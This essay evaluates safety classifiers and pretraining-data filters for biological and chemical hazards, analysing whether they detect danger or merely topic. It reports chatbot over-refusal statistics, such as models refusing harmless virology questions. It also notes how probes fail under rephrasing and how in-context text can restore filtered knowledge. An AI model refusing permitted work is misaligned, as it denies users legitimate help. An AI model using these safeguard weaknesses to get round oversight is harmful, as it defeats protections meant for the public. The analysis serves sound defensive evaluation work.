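*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, includes an example constitution for chemical weapons. Under this constitution, a conversation is harmful if it is about a chemical on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention and covers certain topics, such as acquiring, producing or delivering that chemical. This category is much narrower than chemistry as a whole.

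But the activities are also topics that a text can discuss. A detailed history of how inspectors dismantled a weapons plant concerns a listed chemical and its production. A judge could reasonably flag it, because uplift isn't one of the rule's criteria. The constitution's exemption for "very basic or vague" information about chemical weapons doesn't cover a history this detailed.

The constitution also has a list of harmless categories, which fall into three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text on other subjects, such as phishing scams and computer viruses. The classifier learns to pass the last group because it isn't about chemistry, as with O'Brien and colleagues' cybersecurity documents. The harmless chemistry is included to stop the classifier from flagging all chemistry.

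Most of that harmless chemistry is general explanation, such as the chemistry of cooking, soap or fireworks, so a classifier could satisfy all three groups by flagging advanced chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports errors consistent with this. Its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Both sets are harmless chemistry, so the subject alone can't explain why the second rate is 17 times the first. The classifiers seem to have learned something narrower than the subject, perhaps technical depth within chemistry, which is still different from danger.

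The researchers attribute this mainly to the limits of small classifiers. Among classifiers that were equally good at stopping attacks, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on both tests. If the researchers are right, better models will solve part of the problem without any change to the rules.

Adding examples generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' ability to stop attacks by more than 40%, even though those examples contain no attacks. This probably works because a developer sets the threshold to avoid flagging too many ordinary questions. If the classifier gives those questions lower scores, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

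The researchers had a set of "benign" examples from automated red teaming, in which a model generates test attacks, but left it out because the examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisy. They advise others to check that benign queries "do not approach the classification boundary". Excluding such queries is sensible if nobody can label them reliably, but it also removes the best candidates for matched negatives.

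A judge's earlier training also affects its verdicts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, classifiers built from a model straight out of pretraining did better than those built from a model that had also been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the second model broader ideas of harm, for instance that any discussion of explosives is dangerous, and that these conflicted with the narrower constitution. An ordinary chatbot used as a judge could have the same problem, since it has usually had this kind of training.

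Even a rubric written about uplift may not measure it. The same researchers used rubrics to grade how much harmful information attackers had extracted from a model, and found that the rubrics sometimes failed to distinguish general information from specific content that would increase someone's capability.

### What an F1 score of 0.96 measured

Chen and colleagues compared most of their classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

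F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The prompted constitutional classifier scored 0.96, and the much smaller fine-tuned one scored 0.94.

The team had no labelled documents, so they generated a test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU for the harmless half, and a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP for the harmful half. Both halves used science questions, which made the test harder than one that contrasted weapons with recipes.

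Still, the two halves differ in subject, because the WMDP questions concentrate on weapons-related topics and the MMLU questions cover ordinary coursework. In a hypothetical test with 100 documents in each half, a classifier that recognised only the WMDP topics might flag 97 of the harmful documents and 5 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 95%, its recall 97%, and its F1 score 0.96. A classifier could therefore match the best result without distinguishing harmful from harmless documents on the same subject.

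The test set labels accurate answers to WMDP questions as harmful, but such an answer may be harmless because the questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A judge that correctly marked it as harmless would lose points. The two halves of the test set also came from different versions of the model, which may write differently.

Chen and colleagues also manually reviewed samples of real documents that their classifiers had flagged, and found that these matched the harmful information they wanted to remove. This is better evidence of precision than the synthetic test, although a review of flagged documents can't show what a classifier missed.

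The prompted classifier's lead also disappeared on real data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the fine-tuned classifier. Filtering with this combination slightly raised the trained model's WMDP score instead of lowering it. The fine-tuned classifier did better alone. The team suggests that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt.

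The prompted judge may instead have correctly cleared documents that contained only harmless stand-in knowledge, and a model trained on them would still be able to answer WMDP questions. The score therefore doesn't show whether the judge missed dangerous documents or kept harmless ones.

Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier didn't consistently help either. Chen and colleagues think the classifier may already have been catching much of the harmful text that contained those names. If so, a trained language model and a simple word search flagged many of the same documents, though that could be because the names do accompany harmful content.

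### More detailed rubrics in 2026

Some newer rubrics include the subject on purpose. *SciHazard* (2026) uses a committee of language models to rate scientific queries on two scales. The first is the legal category of the chemical, organism or material involved, and the second is intent, which has four levels from defensive work to explicit weaponisation. A fixed table then converts the two ratings into one of five severity levels.

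The committee only has to decide which official list a substance belongs to, not how dangerous it is, and anyone can check the answer. But two queries about the same substance get the same legal category, so only the intent scale can separate a harmless query from a dangerous one. Intent is a better indicator of danger than subject is, but answering a vague question with a bad purpose may provide little uplift, and a detailed answer to a neutral question may provide a lot.

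*CRC-Screen* (2026) instructs language models to score a protein's hazard from 0 to 1, using its public description and their knowledge of protein families and lists of controlled agents. The lowest band, 0 to 0.2, is for proteins whose descriptions mention no toxicity, virulence or ability to cause disease. A harmless protein with a suspicious description would therefore score higher. This is reasonable for a score that indicates how strongly a protein warrants review by a human expert, but the score would be a poor reason to delete a document without review.

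Some model judges rarely flag harmless sequences. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested several judges on toxins and harmless controls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 78% of the toxins and 12 of the 100 controls, but four other models flagged at most one control each. Some judges didn't answer every request. Claude Opus engaged with only about a third as many toxins as controls. A developer who used it as a filter would have to decide whether to treat unanswered requests as dangerous, even though a model may decline to answer because of the subject.

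None of these three works tests whether a judge with a detailed rubric can separate dangerous from harmless documents on the same subject. The closest evidence comes from how chatbots respond to questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on expert-written biology prompts, 398 that the models should refuse and 144 that they should answer. Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 were about topics close to dangerous ones, such as virology, vaccines and the history of biological weapons.

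Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, though many also answered most of the dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. It wrongly refused about 34 prompts, concentrated in the topics near the boundary. If nearly all of these refusals were on those topics, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions about them. Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Both results suggest that these safeguards respond partly to the subject, although a chatbot's refusals can come from its training as well as from a separate filter.

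Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample. When Marshall and colleagues retested it in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% in their first test, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all its refusals now came from the developer API, where previously none had, so a new or stricter filter was probably responsible. A filter that recognised only biology couldn't have blocked so many more dangerous prompts without also blocking many more harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so the filter may have been responding to practical detail.

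## How to detect the fault by examining errors

A filter that recognises virology and a filter that recognises danger can get similar overall scores, but they make different mistakes. The virology filter removes harmless virology and misses dangerous text on other subjects. An auditor can tell the two filters apart by reading a sample of flagged documents and a sample of passed documents, then counting the errors for each subject.

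### Drawing and labelling the sample

An auditor could work through these steps:

1. Before anyone reads a document, write down what counts as the subject and what counts as dangerous. The definition of danger should be about uplift, so it has to say what kind of reader would gain which ability.
2. Divide the corpus into groups by source (journal papers, web pages, forum posts) and by the filter's score. Draw documents at random from every group, including the ones that the filter passed.
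3. Hide the filter's verdicts. Ask one set of experts to record each document's subject and another set to record whether it is dangerous.
4. Sort the documents into four cells, by subject and by danger, and count how many the filter flagged in each.
5. Using only documents on the subject, compute recall, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents that the filter flags) and AUC.

Having different experts label subject and danger costs more, but it removes a source of error. Someone who has just labeled a document "virology" is more likely to label it "dangerous" as well.

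If the auditor reads equal numbers from groups of unequal size, the results need weighting. Suppose a filter removed 90,000 journal papers and 10,000 forum posts, and experts read 100 of each. They judge 60 of the papers and 95 of the posts to be harmless. The plain average is 77.5%, but nine tenths of the removed documents are papers, so the estimate should be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95%, or 63.5%. For any number of groups,

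estimated rate = Σ (Nₕ / N) × (kₕ / nₕ)

where Nₕ is the number of documents in group h, N is the total, nₕ is the number that the experts read and kₕ is the number of errors among those.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research papers, used this formula to check its own selection. For 122 of the 591 excluded papers, including at least two from each of 41 categories, someone other than the reader who had excluded the paper checked it again. An estimated 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. A sample of 122 was enough because wrong exclusions were fairly common.

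### Comparing errors within the subject

The table shows an invented audit of 1,020 documents, without weights to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Read | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous virology | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Harmless virology | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Dangerous text on other subjects | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Harmless text on other subjects | 600 | 6 | 1% |

Over the whole sample, the filter flags 77% of the dangerous documents and 27% of the harmless ones, a gap of 49 percentage points. This overstates how useful the filter is, because most of the gap exists only because the dangerous documents are mostly about virology and the harmless ones mostly aren't. Within virology, the filter flags 90% of the dangerous documents and 80% of the harmless ones, a gap of 10 points. Outside virology, the gap is 9 points.

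A filter that responded only to subject matter would flag the same share of dangerous and harmless virology, so an auditor should always compare recall with the false-positive rate on harmless texts about the same subject. A recall of 90% is impressive if the filter flags only 5% of harmless virology, but means little if it flags 80%.

Finding 100 dangerous documents is the hard part. If the sample has only ten and the filter flags nine of them, recall is still 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The auditor may have to add dangerous documents that experts already know about. These should preferably come from several sources, because recall measured on documents from a single source may reflect only one way of writing.

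The size of the gap also depends on the threshold, whereas AUC does not and is easy to compute for selected cells of the table. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) does this for classifiers that detect toxic comments. Such classifiers had learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with toxicity. The paper sorts comments by whether they are toxic and whether they mention a given group, then computes one AUC within the group and two that compare the group with everything else.

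When virology replaces the group, the three AUCs distinguish faults that a single overall AUC would combine. The table gives the three AUCs for each of three idealised filters.

| What raises the filter's score | Within virology | Harmless virology against dangerous text elsewhere | Dangerous virology against harmless text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Danger only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
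| Danger, plus a larger bonus for virology | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three filters perfectly rank dangerous virology above harmless text on other subjects. Unfortunately, most comparisons in an ordinary test are of this kind, as in the earlier example of a million documents.

The filter that adds a bonus for virology is much easier to fix than the one that recognises only virology. It ranks virology papers correctly by danger, but it scores even the harmless ones above dangerous text on other subjects. A single threshold therefore fails, but a separate threshold for each subject would work perfectly. Changing thresholds can't fix the filter that recognises only virology, because it gives every virology paper the same score.

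### Twelve documents that a filter removed

As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed, but they printed twelve, two drawn at random from each of six sources in the final training stage. The two-stage filter with the lower threshold had removed these documents, so each contained at least two blocklist terms and failed the classifier's review.

The twelve are enough to try out the sorting step on flagged documents. None of them appears to offer meaningful uplift, though an expert might disagree about a particular one.

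| | Documents |
|---|---|
| On the subject but harmless | A review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease; a study of small RNA molecules in hepatitis B patients; an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics; general ideas for making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria; a popular article on the deadliest viruses |
| Other biomedical research | A news item on lung transplant rejection in mice; a question about a common error in RNA sequencing; advice on analysing proteins in prostate cancer |
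| Passing mention | A report on oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant; an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 |
| Unexplained | A question about obfuscating .NET code; a set of French translation exercises, one of them about drought monitoring |

The Crohn's disease review is the sort of error to expect from a filter that uses topic as a proxy for danger. It is clearly about infectious agents, since it discusses mycobacteria, viruses and gut bacteria as possible causes of a chronic illness, but a doctor or patient might want a model that can answer questions about its contents. The three documents on other biomedical research suggest that the topic the filter detects is much broader than infectious disease.

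The oil report and the basketball entry aren't about biology. The oil report covers production quotas and crude prices, and mentions the virus because lockdowns reduce demand. The basketball entry mentions the pandemic once, to explain why the tournament stopped after a day. O'Brien and colleagues say that non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common source of false positives.

The .NET question is harder to explain. A programmer asks how to make compiled software difficult to reverse engineer, and the answer lists commercial tools. Neither the question nor the answer mentions biology. The exchange came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. O'Brien and colleagues think that most of the documents removed from that site were false positives, but they don't explain this one. They suggest that the classifier may have had trouble with the French in the translation exercises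 because its training data were in English.

The low threshold may have contributed in both cases, because a document fails if any part of it scores above 0.0105. An auditor with access to the filter could check which blocklist terms the document matched and which passage scored highest. This check is useful because an error unrelated to the subject needs a different repair. For example, adding harmless virology to the training data probably wouldn't stop the filter from rejecting the .NET question.

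Twelve documents can show what kinds of errors occur, but not how common they are. Only two of the twelve came from Semantic Scholar, a collection of academic papers that supplied most of the removed documents. Even if the twelve were a simple random sample and none were dangerous, as many as 22% of the removed documents could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the training corpus, because labelling large amounts of data is difficult. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio fell close to guessing. Those scores are good evidence that the filters removed most of the text that teaches the facts on the test, but not evidence about whether they removed dangerous text on subjects the test doesn't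 cover.

Labelling a random sample of 400 removed documents would give the share that are harmless to within about five percentage points, however large the corpus. This would take experts a few weeks at most, and their work would cost little compared with O'Brien and colleagues' $476,000 pretraining contract.

### How precision falls when danger is rare

The blocklist's recall of 98% and precision of 58%, mentioned earlier, come from a test set that contains only the WMDP collections and rewritten versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but it follows from the unrounded figures (98.02% and 58.28%) and the size of the test set, which has 9,782 positive documents and 12,884 negative ones:

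positives flagged = 0.9802 × 9,782 ≈ 9,588

all documents flagged = 9,588 / 0.5828 ≈ 16,452

negatives flagged = 16,452 − 9,588 = 6,864

false-positive rate = 6,864 / 12,884 ≈ 53%

The blocklist therefore flagged more than half of the harmless documents. (These counts imply an accuracy of 69%, which agrees with the reported figure.)

Its precision looked respectable only because 43% of the test documents were positive. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the prevalence, meaning the share of all documents that are positive, then

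precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the table below, and only the prevalence changes.

| Share of documents that are positive | Precision |
|---|---|
| 43% (the test set) | 58% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

At a prevalence of 1%, about 98 of every 100 flagged documents would be harmless.

This calculation applies to a corpus whose harmless documents resemble those in the test set, which are largely biology papers. It would be wrong for the web as a whole, where most pages contain no listed term. The blocklist flagged only 8.42% of the main pretraining corpus, so its false-positive rate there must be far below 53%.

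If the web pages that Llama labelled are typical of everything the blocklist flagged, the blocklist's precision on the web would be roughly 11%, the share of those pages that Llama marked as positive. This implies that about 1% of the corpus was positive and that the blocklist flagged about 7.5% of the rest. So at the same prevalence, the precision could be 2% or 11%, depending on whether the harmless documents are biology papers or ordinary web pages.

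Both figures make the blocklist look better than it is, because "positive" here means only that a document relates to certain topics. If one in a hundred of those documents were dangerous, the blocklist would remove about 900 documents for each dangerous one, even on the more favourable estimate.

On O'Brien and colleagues' other test set, precision fell to 44%. That set adds 7,664 of the web pages that Llama labelled. The blocklist had already flagged all of these added pages, so every harmless one counted as a false positive.

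The calculation above gives about 13,500 false positives on the larger test set. That is 6,636 more than before, which almost exactly matches the 6,637 harmless pages the researchers added. The drop in precision is therefore weak evidence of how the blocklist behaves on new text. Recall on the added pages was also bound to be 100%, because no dangerous page without listed terms could have been added.

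This is a sensible test for the classifier, though. The classifier receives only documents that the blocklist has flagged, and it has to keep the harmless pages among them even when they are full of suspect terms.

### A baseline that learns only the subject

An auditor can also train a second classifier on subject labels alone, so that it learns to recognise virology without any information about danger, and then run both classifiers on the hazard filter's test. If the subject classifier separates dangerous documents from harmless ones almost as well as the filter does, the test provides no evidence that the filter has learned anything more than the subject.

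*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for detectors of malicious chatbot requests. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Some researchers had hoped that these activations would contain a general representation of harmfulness. The probes got more than 98% of requests right on test data from the same sources as their training data. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

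This result shows that the test was too easy to reveal whether the probes also relied on words. It doesn't prove that they did, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways. When Wang and colleagues tested the probes on new datasets, many failed badly. One probe, built on Google's Gemma 3 27B, was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but flagged nothing in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

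A hazard filter might outperform the subject baseline without detecting danger, for instance if it has learned to identify technical papers within virology. The auditor can make the comparison stricter by grouping documents that the subject classifier scores almost equally. Within each group, the hazard filter should give higher scores to the documents that experts labelled dangerous. If it doesn't, its advantage over the baseline probably comes from something other than detecting danger.

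### Pairs of texts that differ in one respect

Virology papers still differ from one another in many other ways, such as length, genre and date. An editor can remove most of these differences by changing only one thing in a text and comparing the two versions.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues developed this into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). A contrast set is a group of texts made from one test example through small edits that usually change the correct answer. For example, an expert might turn a film review's complaints into praise and leave the rest unchanged. The edits should preserve any accidental cues in the original, so that a classifier relying on those cues will get the edited version wrong. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests.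 They estimate that one person needs roughly a week to make a set of about 1,000 examples, although judging biological danger would probably take longer than judging film reviews.

They also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier gets every text right. Consistency is especially useful for finding a topical proxy. Suppose each pair contains a dangerous virology text and a harmless version of it. A filter that recognises only virology will flag both, so it gets exactly one text right in every pair. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Flipping a coin would also give an accuracy of 50%, but a consistency of 25%.

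Testing a hazard filter requires two kinds of document pairs. In one kind, both documents cover the same subject, but only one is dangerous. An expert can make such a pair by taking a document that others have labelled dangerous and replacing the parts that make it usable with a general description. Auditors should not work in the other direction, because writing a dangerous version of a harmless paper would create the kind of text that the filter exists to remove.

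In the other kind of pair, the subject changes but the danger stays the same. Both versions can be harmless, so these pairs are safe to write and share. For example, an editor could rewrite the oil-price report to attribute the lower demand to a dock strike instead of the Omicron variant. If the filter flags the original and passes the new version, the mention of the virus caused the flag.

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes with edited requests, though for a different purpose. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes should have passed all the edited requests, which were harmless, but they flagged most of them. Accuracy fell from about 99% to between 8% and 37%, depending on the dataset and the model.

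These edits changed the subject and the danger together, so the subject can't have caused the errors. Wang and colleagues suspected the phrasing and had GPT-4o reword the harmless requests so they no longer sounded like the harmful ones. Accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase malicious requests. An auditor who tested only for a topical proxy would have missed this, which is a good reason to vary genre and phrasing too.

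Some developers now generate such pairs on a large scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes a classifier that screens users' prompts. For each of its harmful subcategories, a language model wrote harmful prompts and harmless twins with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a prompt about committing arson has a twin about investigating a fire. On seven public tests, the smaller version of the classifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on average and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

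Those are the developer's own figures, and the seven tests don't measure consistency on matched pairs. The pairs went mainly into training, and a classifier could learn the quirks of the model that wrote them. Gardner and colleagues advise keeping similar contrast sets out of the training data for this reason. *HaloGuard 1.0* deliberately allows only a narrow range of harmless neighbours for biological and chemical weapons, so the method may help least with the subjects where hazard filters perform worst.

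Matched texts can also test how a chatbot responds to a change in intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks. Many models that seemed safe on average failed on some versions of a task, a problem that scoring each prompt separately had hidden.

Good results on pairs are weaker evidence than bad ones. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal that a model draws the line in the wrong place but can't confirm that it draws it correctly, because nobody can write every possible variation. A consistency of 0% would show that a hazard filter has the fault, but 95% would not show how it handles dangerous documents that none of the editors thought of.

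### Hiding the subject words

An easier test, which doesn't require experts to rewrite documents, is to mask the words that reveal the subject. The auditor replaces the names of viruses, diseases and specialised techniques with neutral words such as "the sample", then runs the filter again. If many harmless documents drop below the threshold, the filter had flagged them because of those words.

The result is harder to interpret for dangerous documents. Removing the organism's name may make instructions less useful to a reader, so even a filter that measured danger perfectly should score them somewhat lower. A large fall in the scores of both dangerous and harmless documents, until the two groups score about the same, would indicate that the filter is using topic as a proxy for danger.

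Two precautions make the test more reliable. Placeholders make text look odd, which may itself change a classifier's output, so the auditor should mask the same number of randomly chosen words in a second copy and compare the two results. The auditor should also mask enough words to hide the subject, because a virology paper still looks like virology without the virus names. The auditor can keep masking until the subject classifier from the baseline test no longer identifies the subject.

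The opposite test puts alarming words into harmless text. Wang and colleagues used safe questions from a collection called XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Their probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions. An auditor of a biology filter could run a similar test with sentences about a viral video or a computer virus.

### Estimating what the filter missed

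All these tests are better at finding harmless documents that the filter removes than dangerous ones that it passes. To find the dangerous ones, an auditor has to read unflagged documents, and there are far too many to read them all.

Suppose experts read 3,000 randomly chosen documents that the blocklist passed and find nothing dangerous. The true rate could still be above zero, since a sample can easily miss something rare. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence when n cases include no events:

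upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 22% for the twelve printed documents. For samples larger than about 30, it is close to 3/n, where n is the number of documents, so 3,000 documents give a limit of 0.1%.

Even if only a small share of the documents that pass a filter are dangerous, a large corpus can still contain many of them. The blocklist passed 91.58% of about 410 million documents, or roughly 375 million. If 0.1% of those were dangerous, 375,000 dangerous documents would have stayed in.

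Recall would then be very uncertain. Suppose the same audit found that the flagged documents included 34,500 dangerous ones. Recall would be 100% if the filter had missed none and 8% if it had missed 375,000, and the sample of 3,000 can't rule out either case.

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to find relevant documents for a court case. They call the share of the unreviewed pile that is relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion with a 2% margin of error. But 2% of 375 million is 7.5 million. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that even samples of this size estimate recall only coarsely, so they may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

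Reading more documents helps an auditor little. To show that fewer than 1,000 dangerous documents remained among the 375 million, experts would have to read about 1.1 million and find no dangerous ones. At five minutes per document, that would take about 94,000 hours.

The limit of 0.1% also assumes that the experts recognise every dangerous document they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials that report no side effects, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the experts recognise only 70% of the dangerous documents, the limit rises to 0.14%, or about 536,000 documents.

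Auditors can learn more by sampling where misses seem most likely, for example among documents with exactly one blocklist term. If there were 5 million of these and a sample of 3,000 contained nothing dangerous, at most about 5,000 dangerous documents would remain in that group. Auditors couldn't use this sample to estimate how many remain among the other 370 million documents, which include any dangerous text that uses none of the listed terms.

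## What models trained on filtered data lost and kept

A developer can check a filter by training one model on the filtered corpus and another on the full corpus, then giving both the same tests. This is useful because auditors can't read enough documents to know how much dangerous text the filter missed. If the filter removed only dangerous text, the model trained on filtered data should do worse on dangerous knowledge and equally well on everything else, including harmless virology. It should do worse on harmless virology too if the filter removed virology in general.

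O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both made this comparison for text, but neither reported a separate score for harmless virology. A more recent experiment on protein sequences measured losses throughout the subject that the filter removed.

### Four combinations of filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion from the main corpus and 50 billion from the final stage. The researchers repeated a small part of the filtered models' data so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

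Tricks for answering multiple-choice questions can inflate scores on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, gets 46% of the questions right. The team therefore made two stricter versions of the test. For the "robust" version, they discarded 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

The other version has 1,076 completion-style questions, and the options never appear together in the prompt. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for the answer's length and count the answer with the highest adjusted probability as the model's choice. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

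The table shows results for the unfiltered model and four combinations of filters. "Two-stage" means the blocklist followed by the classifier at its lower threshold.

| Filter on main corpus | Filter on final stage | Robust multiple choice | Completion-style | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
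| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

All four filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the completion-style questions. They scored about 10 points above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions, either because they still knew some of the facts or because they used shortcuts the team hadn't removed.

With 868 questions, each robust score has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences among the four filtered models mean little. When each filter was used throughout training, the two-stage filter lowered this score as much as the blocklist did (35.25% against 35.37%), even though its classifier had returned nearly half of the blocklisted documents to the final stage of training. Removing those documents too, as the blocklist did, had no effect that the test could detect.

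Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. To test whether the filter had hurt scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions about biology, the researchers trained two finished models, one unfiltered and one filtered, on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents that had passed the blocklist. The unfiltered model's robust score rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model's from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap stayed at about 10 points.

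### A filter that removed far less

The research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford developed the models together. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation page for the released models, includes results for a fifth filter. That filter used the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and removed between a ninth and a fifth as many documents as the blocklist alone did.

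This model scored 38.02% on the robust questions and 29.37% on the completion-style ones. Its drop from the unfiltered model's scores was about three fifths as large as that of the model trained with the blocklist throughout. The unfiltered model therefore learned a large share of what the test measures from the documents that the classifier scored highest, as one would expect, since the classifier was trained on the papers behind the test questions.

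A developer who wants scores close to chance would still have to remove more than this filter did. But these results give little support for removing everything on the blocklist, since the two-stage filter at the lower threshold led to the same scores while keeping many of those documents.

### What the general scores can hide

O'Brien and colleagues report no degradation of "unrelated capabilities". Overall MMLU scores fell by 0.10 to 1.76 percentage points. The larger losses were in the two models whose final-stage data was filtered by the blocklist alone, which would make sense if that filter removed more useful science.

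The difference could also be chance. Before the final stage, three EleutherAI models scored 42.80% on MMLU without a filter, 43.46% with the blocklist and 41.04% with the two-stage filter. The model with the gentler two-stage filter scored lower than the one with the harsher blocklist, which makes no sense as an effect of filtering. Gaps of a point or two between individual training runs are therefore weak evidence about a filter's effect.

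A separate average over four general tests was higher for some filtered models than for the unfiltered model. It was 56.05% without a filter and 57.88% with the blocklist on the main corpus and the two-stage filter in the final stage. Nearly all of this gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63.03% to 47.08% during the final stage, so this score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering, and the gain may not mean that the filters improved the models.

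The team also measured knowledge of school and college biology, which they describe as relevant but benign knowledge that a model should keep. They plot these scores without giving exact figures, and say that filtering had only minor effects on general capabilities. This measure leaves out virology and medical genetics, so it can't show whether the models lost harmless knowledge within the filtered subject.

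The overall MMLU score does include both sections, but it could hide a large loss. Suppose a model scored 45% on each before filtering and could only guess afterwards. Each section's score would fall by 20 points, and if all 57 sections counted equally, the overall score would fall by

2 × 20 / 57 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Three of the four filtered models lost more than this. Their published scores are compatible with a total loss of both sections, but they don't show that the models lost their virology knowledge, since the drop could be in other sections or be noise. Li and colleagues saw a total loss when they used unlearning, which reduced one model's virology score to about chance.

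This would be easy to settle, because the models are public and anyone could test them on the two missing sections. A drop in the virology score would need some interpretation, since some virology questions resemble those in WMDP-Bio. An expert could sort the questions first and count only those that any medical student should be able to answer.

### Facts lost, reading kept

A model that has never learned a fact may still be able to use it when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP forget set. For each one, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

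The filters therefore removed facts but not the ability to read technical biology, at least at the level these questions require. An attacker who can supply the missing text could exploit this, but it could also help restore harmless knowledge. The researchers suggest that a company running a filtered model could let only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use papers. A vaccine researcher could then get answers that the model couldn't give from memory.

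The team also added false biology to the final stage of training. They had Claude write two false versions of the forget papers. One replaced advanced facts with plausible errors, and the other kept each paragraph's main subject but filled the paragraph with misplaced school-level vocabulary about cells. Training on these texts often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores, even though the texts should have taught them nothing true about biological threats.

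O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false texts made the models more attuned to biological concepts, which helped the models guess, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, part of a WMDP-Bio score reflects familiarity with the language of biology, and a filter could lower the score just by reducing that familiarity.

### The price of suppressing the score further

Developers can also suppress knowledge after training. Circuit breaking, the main alternative that O'Brien and colleagues tested, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of chosen material while leaving other processing unchanged. On its own, it reduced the unfiltered model's robust score to 29.49%, lower than any filter did.

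Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the forget papers, about 305 million tokens. Teaching a model facts it never learned is harder than recovering facts that were suppressed.

Combining the two methods lowered the score further, but sometimes also greatly reduced scores on general tests. According to EleutherAI, the model with the blocklist throughout and circuit breaking scored 25.00% on the robust questions. Its MMLU score fell to 39.45%, more than five points below the unfiltered model's, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 55.75% to 48.03%.

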